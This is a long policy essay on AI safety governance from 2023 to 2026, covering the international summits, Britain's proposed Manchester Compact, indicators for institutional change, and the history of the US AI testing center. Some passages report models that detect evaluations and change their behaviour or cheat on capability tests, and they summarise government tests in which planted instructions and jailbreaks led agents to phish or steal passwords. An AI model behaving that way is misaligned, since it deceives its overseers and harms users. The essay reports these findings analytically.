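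Many of the companies had met the deadline, according to CSIS, but none presented its framework at the main event, where they showed off new products. People who wanted to discuss frameworks and emerging security threats met in hotels around the city, in sessions that Ó hÉigeartaigh says they organized in a hurry. The summit's organizers moved discussion of the new scientific report on AI risk to a back room.

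One session did discuss voluntary reporting in general. Speakers complained that the various pledges were complicating things for developers and producing patchy results, and said legislation might be necessary, according to *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025). Outsiders were left to check the Seoul promises company by company. After the deadline, a civil society group released a tracker of them, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

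So no government had to say publicly whether a framework was good enough, and no company had to defend a thin or missing one in front of its peers. That was probably the most practical loss in Paris, because the Seoul commitments had no penalties and the closest substitute was embarrassment at the next summit.

### Loss or broadening?

Many of the scientists and campaigners who had been enthusiastic about Bletchley see a loss for safety. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, called the draft statement's omission of catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Transformer, which had leaked the draft, found the final statement identical. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity, although his complaint was not only about safety. He also wanted the next summit to discuss keeping democracies in the lead and preparing for economic disruption,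 according to Euronews (2025).

Ó hÉigeartaigh makes this case best. The United Nations, the OECD, the G20 and other bodies were already discussing the wider effects of AI and how to share its benefits. The Bletchley summit added a place to discuss the most advanced models and the most extreme dangers. France turned the summit into another general meeting, which duplicated the other bodies' work and removed a forum that none of them offered.

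Defenders of the Paris summit can reply that Bletchley had left out most of the world. Countries without reliable power, computing or trained staff have good reasons to put access to AI ahead of the chance that a future model escapes control, and they had little say in 2023. The Paris statement added the African Union Commission and dozens of new governments as signatories. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* credits the organizers with bringing the "Majority World" to the table. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, who were otherwise critical, wrote that they thought the summit had put the sustainability of AI on the international political agenda for good. Not every signatory thought it was abandoning the earlier work. The Australian Department of Industry described the statement as building on Bletchley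 and Seoul.

The broader agenda produced few firm commitments. New America wanted more detail on specific problems and more commitments initiated by poorer countries. In New Delhi, the signatories mostly "take note" of voluntary charters and playbooks. Adding subjects also didn't justify dropping safety. France held several days of events, plus about 100 side events, and could have made time for the safety frameworks.

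Campos and Touzet favored splitting future summits into two tracks, one for frontier AI and one for the uses of AI in the public interest. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that steering the Indian summit back toward Bletchley's goals would be a mistake, because mixing the subjects would dilute all of them. He wanted a separate process for security, led at first by Britain and the US, and expected Washington to accept a narrow focus on the most advanced models more readily than broad regulation. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* later gave Europeans similar advice, recommending that they avoid the label "AI safety" and talk to Americans about catastrophic risk or cybersecurity. When the administration returned to reviewing models, it began with hacking, which suggests that this advice was sensible.

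Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote that a major security incident might change the politics. In November 2026 a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and the government suspected the attackers had used AI.

### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham had already said in September that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek a global agreement on AI. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). By the end of November he was speaking more urgently. According to Faisal (2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*), the leaders of the UK AI Security Institute wrote to him on November 29 that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and that they saw no reliable evidence that current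 techniques could make more capable systems safe.

Burnham appeared before a parliamentary committee the next day. He warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for what he called the Manchester Compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
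- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Much of this already appeared in the company promises of 2023 and 2024. The Compact moves human control to the top and asks for quick incident reports. But Burnham has not yet named any signatories, thresholds or penalties. The institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and those may fill some of the gaps.

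The first guardrail has the biggest gap. If the institute is right, no developer can currently guarantee that its models will do what people want, so governments would be agreeing to a condition that nobody can be sure of meeting. They would need to decide what happens until developers can give that guarantee. The companies that made commitments at Seoul promised to hold back models they could not make safe enough. A Compact without a comparable provision would be weaker than those 2024 commitments.

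The third guardrail depends on access to models, and companies were slow to give the British institute that access after Bletchley. A useful agreement would state which models the experts can see, how long before release, and what they may publish. It would also set a date for reviewing companies' compliance and name someone other than the host to organize the review. The G20 presidency changes every year, so a British project could fade in 2028 as Bletchley's did in Paris.

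On the other hand, the G20 includes both the US and China, and its leaders meet whether or not the host cares about AI. The US might accept some of the content, since the White House Accord already provides for outside auditors, which is close to the third guardrail. It seems less likely to accept public disclosure, which the Accord leaves out. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, company pressure and a tight timetable as obstacles.

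To support the plan, Burnham's government added £500 million to its budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defenses and protecting public services. He also offered other countries the institute's help and will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. But a British AI law must wait for the international agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In her July 2025 letter, Twycross had called the government "clear in our ambition" to legislate, but insisted that any law must fit a global approach.

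Parliament doesn't need other countries' consent to require developers operating in Britain, including Google DeepMind in London, to report incidents and admit independent testers. Ministers reasonably worry about burdening companies with rules that don't match those elsewhere, but a British law would give other governments a working example to copy, and Britain would have rules in place even if the G20 produced only another declaration.

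## How can one tell whether a safety practice endured, changed purpose or was abandoned?

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Two months later Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, listed the same change among the signs of a retreat, because the center had also taken on the job of protecting American companies from foreign regulation. Both descriptions are accurate, but Carson and Kraus disagree about which facts matter.

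### The argument that the consensus collapsed

Kraus makes the fullest case. In 2023 the G7 governments wrote a code of conduct asking developers to test for biological threats and for models that copy themselves. Their 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety" and focuses mainly on strain on power grids and the risk that some people will miss out on the technology. NATO planned to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted some extra risk to do so. AI companies let a pledge to protect elections expire at the end of 2024, and nobody proposed a new one at the next Munich Security Conference.

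Kraus attributes only part of this to Trump. France turned against binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, 18 months after proposing them, as the French startup Mistral was beginning to grow. If commercial hopes caused much of the shift, a different US president would not necessarily reverse it.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of testing how models behave, describes a "verification retreat". Its evidence includes the renaming of the British and US institutes and of the summits. These changes had different causes, but all of them moved public attention away from checking models for catastrophic risk before release. The paper also describes a loss inside the companies, where researchers at some of the largest, though not at Anthropic, have scaled back their attempts to fully reverse-engineer models. More recently, Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government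 capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary, argued that the government must rebuild its own expertise.

Some people who believe in the collapse of AI safety are pleased about it. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, titled his 2025 piece *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. At the other extreme, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called the Paris summit's statement actively harmful in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* and approved of Britain's refusal to sign it.

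Much of this evidence consists of names, agendas and declarations, which had little force even in 2023. Kraus concedes that American states were still passing AI laws, standards bodies were still working and several institutes were testing models together, but he calls such cases "increasingly the exception rather than the norm". He published that in August 2025, a month before California enacted its frontier AI law and ten months before Trump ordered a voluntary review of unreleased models.

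### The argument that safety became routine

In CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, Laura Caroli, who had criticized the Paris summit, makes the best case that safety practices quietly became institutionalized. She compares nine texts: six state bills, the Seoul commitments, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce their models' risks. Three of the state bills, in California, New York and Illinois, had won approval by June 2026, although the federal administration opposed state regulation of AI.

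The states' approaches were also becoming more alike. New York amended its law within months to match California's more closely, which IAPP's *The new frontier* calls an example of the "Sacramento Effect", the tendency of California's rules to spread. The German Marshall Fund counted nine state bills on developer transparency, four from Democrats, four from Republicans and one with sponsors from both parties. It also noted that Trump's budget office still required federal agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, in language similar to some Biden-era policies.

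Another argument for this view is that dangerous models will force governments to act, whoever is in charge. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how, in spring 2026, officials who had mocked fears about AI began planning reviews of new models after seeing how well Anthropic's Mythos could develop cyberattacks. The argument is convincing for hacking, where a company can quickly show officials the danger, but less so for loss of control, which may be impossible to demonstrate until it is too late to prepare.

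Caroli's convergence can also be explained by which bills passed. The modest bills that became law mirror what leading companies were already doing, and the tougher ones failed. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement. The states still disagree about whether developers must hire outside evaluators. So the parts of the 2023 consensus that became routine are largely the ones that burdened companies least. Five of her nine texts are promises, proposals, or bills that had failed or not yet passed, so they are better evidence of what people were willing to write down than of what anyone had to do.

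### The argument that safety became national security

A third group thinks the institutions survived but now serve different purposes. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) distinguishes safety, which means preventing harm in general, including unintended harm, from security, which usually implies an attacker. A model that escapes its developer's control without an outside attack fits awkwardly under "security", so the new name may narrow what an institute looks for.

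AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* interprets the renaming of Britain's institute as a change of purpose. In its view, the British institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory signaled a turn toward military use of frontier AI. Two of AI Now's researchers, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), go further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They accuse AI developers and safety organizations of "safety revisionism", which means taking terms such as "red-teaming" from safety engineering, loosening their definitions and using them to speed up military adoption.

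Khlaaf and Myers West compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed that a nuclear plant should expose a person to no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. He also thought that in a democracy experts should estimate risks and others should decide how much is acceptable. Nobody has set such a limit for frontier AI, and at the Seoul summit governments let companies choose their own thresholds. If Khlaaf and Myers West are right, the 2025 retreat destroyed less than either of the other groups thinks, because the 2023 consensus lacked the most important part of a safety regime.

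Other writers in this group study the politics of the change. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analyzed 25 American speeches and statements. They define securitization as presenting a technology as a security issue to justify exceptional treatment. They first submitted the article in November 2024, before Trump returned to office, so he probably didn't start the trend. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht warns against treating AI's move into national security as inevitable.

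Trump's 2026 review scheme fits this third view well because it focuses on hacking and relies on the NSA. But the 2023 agenda already included tests for hacking and weapons, so an intelligence agency that takes over such tests may be continuing the same practice. To find out, one has to look at what the testers do.

### Four ways an institution can change

Political scientists have studied this problem in older institutions. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* distinguishes four forms of change by what happens to the existing rules.

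| Form | What happens | Their example | A possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | Markets overtaking state-controlled trade in China and Cuba | Trump's voluntary cyber review in place of Biden's reporting duty, after a 17-month gap |
| Layering | Old rules stay, and people add new ones beside them | Vouchers added to a system of neighborhood schools | State laws that require developers to publish the frameworks they had promised at Seoul |
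| Drift | Rules stay the same while circumstances change | Japan's ruling party leaving electoral districts alone as voters moved to cities | A threshold of 10^26 operations that covers more models each year as training runs grow |
| Conversion | Rules stay the same, but people use them for a new purpose | The YMCA turning from a religious mission to community work | A testing institute that moves from all severe risks to hacking alone |

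Mahoney and Thelen predict the likely form of change from whether an institution's defenders can block changes and how much freedom the people who apply its rules have to interpret them. If the defenders are weak, opponents can replace tight rules, while loose rules favor conversion. Strong defenders can usually prevent both, but they find it harder to stop opponents from adding rules to a tight institution or letting a loose one go out of date.

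The American cases fit this theory quite well. Biden's reporting duty had an exact threshold, and Trump revoked it when nobody could stop him. The US testing institute had no better protection, but its mission was vague enough to redirect, and officials kept the institute. The EU's AI Act has many more defenders with a say over amendments, so one would expect additions and delays there more than repeal. These three cases were picked with hindsight, so they support the theory only weakly.

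The scheme doesn't cover abandonment, because all four forms apply only where some rule remains. Ministers at Seoul, for example, abandoned their plan to agree on shared risk thresholds, letting it lapse without a replacement.

### Counting rules and weighing them

The four forms are easier to define than to detect. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, complained that scholars had written much about drift, conversion and layering without producing clear indicators of them. Research on policy dismantling, or how governments cut back their own policies, offers some measures, and Radaelli and Rangoni (2025) explain the main two in *Regulation and its metrics*.

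Density is the number of things a government regulates in a field and the number of instruments it uses. Intensity is how strict those instruments are and how widely they apply. A government increases density by regulating carbon dioxide as well as sulfur dioxide, and increases intensity by lowering the permitted emissions or extending the limit to smaller power plants. Later work added "formal intensity", meaning the money, staff and procedures available for carrying out a policy. Governments can cut a policy without announcing anything, for example by leaving a welfare payment unchanged while prices rise.

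In US federal policy, the cyber review and the White House Accord had replaced Biden's reporting duty by October 2026. The number of instruments rose, but their intensity fell because the two new ones are voluntary. Researchers have long used such counts, including the number of pages in the Federal Register, although a single page can contain a strict ban.

Radaelli and Rangoni also distinguish a government's decisions (outputs) from the effects of those decisions (outcomes). For example, a state can pass AI laws without making any model safer.

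### Eight indicators for AI safety

A practice has endured if people still do it for the same purpose, on the models that matter, with a similar effect. It has changed purpose if the staff, money or powers remain but serve another goal. It has been abandoned if nobody does it any more, even if an office still carries its name. Eight indicators help distinguish these outcomes, though each can mislead.

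Legal basis is the first thing to check, because a practice required by statute is harder to end than one that was only promised. It also matters whether the rule is binding, how precise it is, and whether an independent body can interpret and enforce it. But scholars who score institutions on these features have rated the same institution both strongly and weakly legal, depending on which feature they weighted most. Statutes can also become stronger or weaker through use. Mahoney and Thelen recall that Congress made the 1964 provision creating the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission weak more or less on purpose. Officials and civil rights groups then took cases to court and turned it into one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

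Budgets are easy to find, but a total can mislead by combining several purposes, as Burnham's extra £500 million does. An analyst should adjust budgets for inflation and compare them with the number and complexity of the models that need testing.

Headcount alone doesn't show whether a testing body has kept its expertise, so it also matters who works there. A body that replaces ten specialists in biological weapons with ten press officers has the same headcount, while one that cuts staff can keep its expertise by using contractors. Vacancies at the top are also informative. In November 2026 the US institute had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

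Testers' access to models can be judged by which models they get, how long before release they get them, and whether the developer can refuse. A signed agreement proves little, as the British institute learned after Bletchley. The think tank CNAS (2025) expects voluntary sharing with the US government to become less adequate as transparency becomes more costly for companies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behavior, so even generous access may give false results.

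Outsiders can check published work, but a lack of publications is harder to interpret. ABC News reported that the US institute had stopped publishing its research. The research may have stopped, or it may have become secret. Three months earlier, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) had described secret safety measures. Public accountability suffers in either case, but testing suffers only if the research ended. Conversely, a stream of papers on easy subjects is not evidence that a practice is healthy.

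A testing body's independence depends on who appoints and dismisses its head, who sees its findings first, and whether it can publish them against the wishes of a minister or a company. Formal charts can omit much of this. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the institute's staff, who officially belong to the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Yet closeness to power may give testers more influence over a release than they had as a neglected independent body. Testers who are free from ministers can also still depend on the companies whose models they need.

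The most important indicator is whether findings affect decisions, for example by delaying a release, changing a safeguard or altering a rule. It is also the hardest to observe. Developers who expect a strict test may fix their models in advance, so an effective testing body can appear to find little and change nothing. Developers can also delay a launch for commercial reasons and credit the testers.

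Finally, surviving a change of government is a good test of whether a practice depends on particular people, but governments change rarely, so one survival may be luck. A new government may also keep an office because closing it is not worth the trouble, then neglect it.

One way to use such a list is to follow Rost, who rates AI governance arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing and gives the evidence for each rating so that others can dispute it. He acknowledges that another analyst might rate borderline cases differently. The same is true here, and adding the eight ratings into one score would hide the most important disagreements.

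### An invented testing office

The indicators can also move in opposite directions. In 2026 the US institute signed early-access agreements with three more developers, as CSIS notes, and later that year it stopped publishing research. These facts are easier to interpret with complete numbers, which no real institute provides, so suppose a country has a Frontier Testing Office with the following record.

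| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $20 million | $36 million |
| Spending on tests for severe risks | $16 million | $12 million |
| Spending on work for the defense ministry | $0 | $20 million |
| Administration | $4 million | $4 million |
| Staff | 80 | 120 |
| Frontier models released in the country | 10 | 15 |
| Models the office tested before release | 8 | 9 |
| Public reports | 12 | 3 |
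| Changes the office recommended to developers | 24 | 18 |
| Recommended changes that developers made | 12 | 3 |

The country's new government, elected in 2025, kept the office and persuaded parliament to give it a permanent legal basis, but had the office's head report to the national security adviser instead of the science minister.

The new law and the office's survival under a new government could support the view that safety became routine. The office's budget rose by 80% and its staff by 50%, and it tested one more model than before.

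Someone who believes there was a collapse would reply that the office tested 80% of new models in 2024 and 60% in 2026. Over the same period, total spending on those tests fell by a quarter, and spending per tested model fell from $2 million to about $1.3 million. The number of public reports fell by three quarters. Developers made half of the recommended changes in 2024 and one in six in 2026.

Defense ministry work took up the whole $16 million increase plus $4 million that had paid for safety tests, and now accounts for 56% of the budget. On these figures, the third view explains the most because it accounts for both the budget's growth and the decline in money for safety tests. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, the new law is layering and the defense work is conversion. There is also some drift, because the office tested about as many models as before while companies released 50% more.

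More information could change this conclusion. If the office also wrote ten classified reports on frontier models in 2026, its total output rose from 12 reports to 13. Output would then no longer be evidence of collapse, though the public would still see much less of the office's work.

The recommendations are also ambiguous. The office recommended three changes per tested model in 2024 and two in 2026. Developers may have been submitting safer models, or the testers, who had a third less money per model, may have been missing more problems. To find out, the government could give three of the nine models to an outside team with the same access. If that team also found about two serious problems per model, the models had probably improved. If it found five, the office's tests had become worse.

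Developers' refusals need a similar check. They may have rejected 15 of the 18 recommendations because the easy fixes were already done and the remaining ones were expensive, or because they no longer took the office seriously. The severity of the problems the rejected recommendations addressed would help show which. If most of them involved serious dangers, such as help with making a pathogen, the office had lost much of its influence over releases despite its new legal basis.

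## What became of the US government's testing institute?

The US testing institute has had three official names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It stayed inside NIST throughout, and its staff kept testing models.

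### Two new names

The administration first considered a milder change. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) cited two sources who expected the change within days. Under an early draft of the announcement, the institute would have kept largely the same responsibilities, including international work. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a final name without the word "safety."

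Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. But the institute had never had the power to regulate anyone. A week earlier he had described a place where companies could have a model checked for safety, which was close to the institute's old job. He added, "we're not going to regulate it", as ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports.

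Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by Harvard's Kennedy School, took the new name as a sign that priorities had really shifted from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. ARI, as noted above, thought the old mission was continuing.

The second renaming followed Trump's "super intelligence" order of September 2026. The new name keeps the word "standards" but does not restore "safety". NIST's main web page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* and was last edited on September 30, the day after the order.

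### The mission, line by line

The Commerce Department described the institute's job in its November 2023 founding announcement. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy, and ETCentric reproduced parts of the June 2025 description. The current description is on NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

| Subject | November 2023 | June 2025, and in nearly the same words autumn 2026 |
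|---|---|---|
| Standards | Help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Write guidelines to measure and improve security; help industry develop voluntary standards |
| AI-made content | Develop standards for authenticating it | No counterpart |
| Risks | Give researchers places to test for emerging risks and address known impacts | Make voluntary agreements with developers; lead unclassified tests for national security risks, above all "demonstrable" ones such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
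| Foreign models | No counterpart | Compare American and adversary systems; look for backdoors and malign influence in the latter |
| Other agencies | Work with partners in government, industry, universities and civil society | Develop tests with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Other countries | Coordinate with similar institutes in allied countries | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad; ensure US dominance of international standards |

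The main change from the 2025 text to the 2026 text is that "SI" replaces "AI". The 2026 text also refers to "NIST staff" instead of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, the division that the center was supposed to work with on standards. We can therefore learn a good deal about the center's purpose from the first renaming but almost nothing from the second.

Lutnick's version removed the work on authenticating content and the broad phrase about known impacts, which could have covered bias. It kept tests for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons, which were the core of the 2023 consensus, and added duties concerning rivalry with other countries. A testing body that also has to argue against foreign regulation has a conflict of interest, because an alarming finding about an American model would be a good argument for regulating it.

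For catastrophic risk, the most important word in the statement is "demonstrable". Loss of control is much harder to demonstrate than hacking, so a strict reading would leave that risk to others. But the statement introduces its three examples with "such as", which gives the staff some room, and they seem to have used it. One of the center's recent research posts deals with models that cheat on tests of their abilities, and one of its recent guides covers incidents during training and evaluation, while the model is still with its developer.

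### Agreements with five developers

The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the institute in August 2024 survived the change of president. The center renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's May 5, 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not say in the announcement which terms had changed. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the same day, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five.

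The agreements let government staff test models before and after release. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that testers could measure what the models were able to do, including what the safeguards would normally block. Experts from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

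The center had better access to models in 2026 than the institute had in 2024. It also seems to have continued the institute's work. By the end of 2024 the staff had tested a few models with their British colleagues, and eighteen months later they were doing so regularly and for more companies. But the agreements remained voluntary, and the center still could not stop a release.

### Testing DeepSeek and Z.ai

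Nearly all of the center's public results are about Chinese models. The Action Plan directed the center to study them, and the center published its first large study on September 30, 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately by the center and its partners.

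The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Testers also planted malicious instructions in the material that AI agents were working with. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, using tools such as email. Those built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey the planted instructions, and some sent phishing emails or stole passwords in the simulation. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

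Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates". The center also counted how often the models repeated inaccurate claims favored by the Chinese Communist Party, which the Biden-era institute had not been set up to study. The hijacking and jailbreak tests would have been useful under any administration, but the report's presentation was political.

The next report was more restrained. In April 2026 the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. To combine the scores, the staff borrowed item response theory, a method for grading exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

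p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, it has an even chance.

The center then converts abilities to a scale like chess ratings, on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task about 14 times higher. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

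DeepSeek had reported that V4 matched American models only two months old. The center got a different result partly because it used tests that were not public, which a developer cannot train for. It also chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, a sensible guard against the suspicion that it would pick tests that favored American models. It found that V4 was cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, which was awkward for Washington. In 2025 it had found DeepSeek more expensive than its American equivalent.

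Next, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. Overall, it matched GPT-5.2, an American model released about six months earlier. In hacking, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months old.

One of the hacking tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can from each flaw, and it earns points for each stage it reaches. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the points, against 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it didn't refuse any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for the same kind of help without stating a malicious purpose.

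The model resisted planted instructions better than the DeepSeek models of 2025, and none of the publicly known attacks worked on it. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. The staff pointed out that anyone running an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so these results show only the minimum a determined user could get from it.

This work is serious and mostly concerns the dangers that governments worried about at Bletchley, but it has an obvious slant. The public can read in detail how well a Chinese model helps with hacking, while findings from tests of unreleased American models, whose developers the US government can most easily influence, mostly stay with the government and the companies. The last detailed public tests focused on American models were the joint ones with the British institute in late 2024. Since then, the center's reports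 have included American models mainly for comparison.

### Standards and guidance

The center has steadily produced work on measurement, NIST's traditional business. NIST lists papers on the statistics of AI tests and on the difficulty of monitoring AI systems after release. An initiative on AI agents aims for systems that act securely for their users and work with one another. The center also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, evaluate models during procurement. That help may matter more than it sounds, because agencies can decline to buy a model even if no one has the authority to block its sale.

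NIST is taking public comments until February 22, 2027, on the main document still open, a draft called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. Uplift is the help that a model gives beyond what a person could already do, and it is what one most wants to know about a model's weapons risk. A model that corrects a beginner's failed experiment provides much more uplift than one that recites a textbook available in a library. Developers can agree that uplift matters and still measure it badly, so common methods would be valuable to every developer with a safety framework.

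A related project began under the institute's old name and was published under its new one. In February 2025, the institute made a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and data for AI developers. The result, DualChem, appeared in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best scored about 67%. Even when models recognized that a question could be dangerous, they usually answered it. Government officials had picked chemistry as the subject, which suggests that their interest in weapons risks did not depend on who was president.

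### How the center lost influence in 2026

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the most detailed account of what went wrong, concludes that nobody was trying to close the center but that the administration had sidelined it.

In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new leader, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. Chris Fall had replaced him by the time of the May agreements. Later in May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models.

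That spring and summer the government also made its first real decisions about individual frontier models, restricting Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and delaying OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Testing institutes exist to inform decisions like these. The center seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the model could do. But the test results apparently had little effect on the outcome, which came from a contest among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks. The decision formally belonged to the Commerce Department, the center's parent.

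The missing web pages are weak evidence, showing little more than embarrassment or carelessness. The center's July reports still included comparison versions of American models with some safeguards switched off, which suggests that developers kept cooperating. Burns's removal is more worrying, since a director who knows that the White House can dismiss him within a week, partly over a past employer, has reason to be careful about what he reports.

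The Mythos and Fable episode is the most telling because the government began to intervene without relying much on its own testers. The old institute had no say over releases either, and nobody in 2024 had to act on its findings. Executive Order 14409 then gave the NSA the deciding role and NIST only a consulting one. The center's position could still improve, since it would reportedly have a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards, according to Transformer.

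Transformer found that Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's on GPT-5.6 credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities, but credit the American center with none. The center may have found some that the companies or the government did not disclose, but outsiders cannot point to a safeguard in those models that its work improved.

Yet the center kept its expertise. Its head of AI safety in mid-2026 was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that its testing and research were continuing as before.

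### What resumed after the June halt

The halt on publishing was short. The dates on the center's work allow a fairly exact reconstruction:

- May 1: the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, the last assessment before the halt
- July 8: staff finish the assessment of GLM-5.2
- July 17: CAISI (2026) publishes it, eleven weeks after the previous one
- July 23: a joint test with Britain of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)
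- After August 14: an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released that day
- After the renaming at the end of September: the guide to incidents and the draft on uplift

The center was publishing assessments again by mid-July, and guidance followed in the autumn. All three of the later assessments concern Chinese open-weight models, which fits the center's instructions. They therefore don't show whether officials would let the center publish a finding that embarrassed an American developer.

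In November, ABC News reported an end to the center's publishing. The new guidance shows that this isn't true of all the center's work, but it may be true of model assessments. The latest assessment on NIST's list calls its subject an "AI model", so it probably dates from before the change of vocabulary. The center may have had no important new model to report on, or officials may have imposed a second halt. The lack of a permanent leader probably made it harder to get reports approved.

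### Money, staff and the bill in Congress

The center is small. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same ceiling as in fiscal 2024, when it first funded the institute. Including part of a loan from a federal fund for technology upgrades, the center had about $15 million to spend in 2026, according to Transformer. The British institute had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. It therefore had nearly twice as much money per employee, which matters because testers need expensive computing and could earn far more at the companies they test.

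On June 25, 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give the center a permanent legal basis. The bill, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money each year through a separate spending law.

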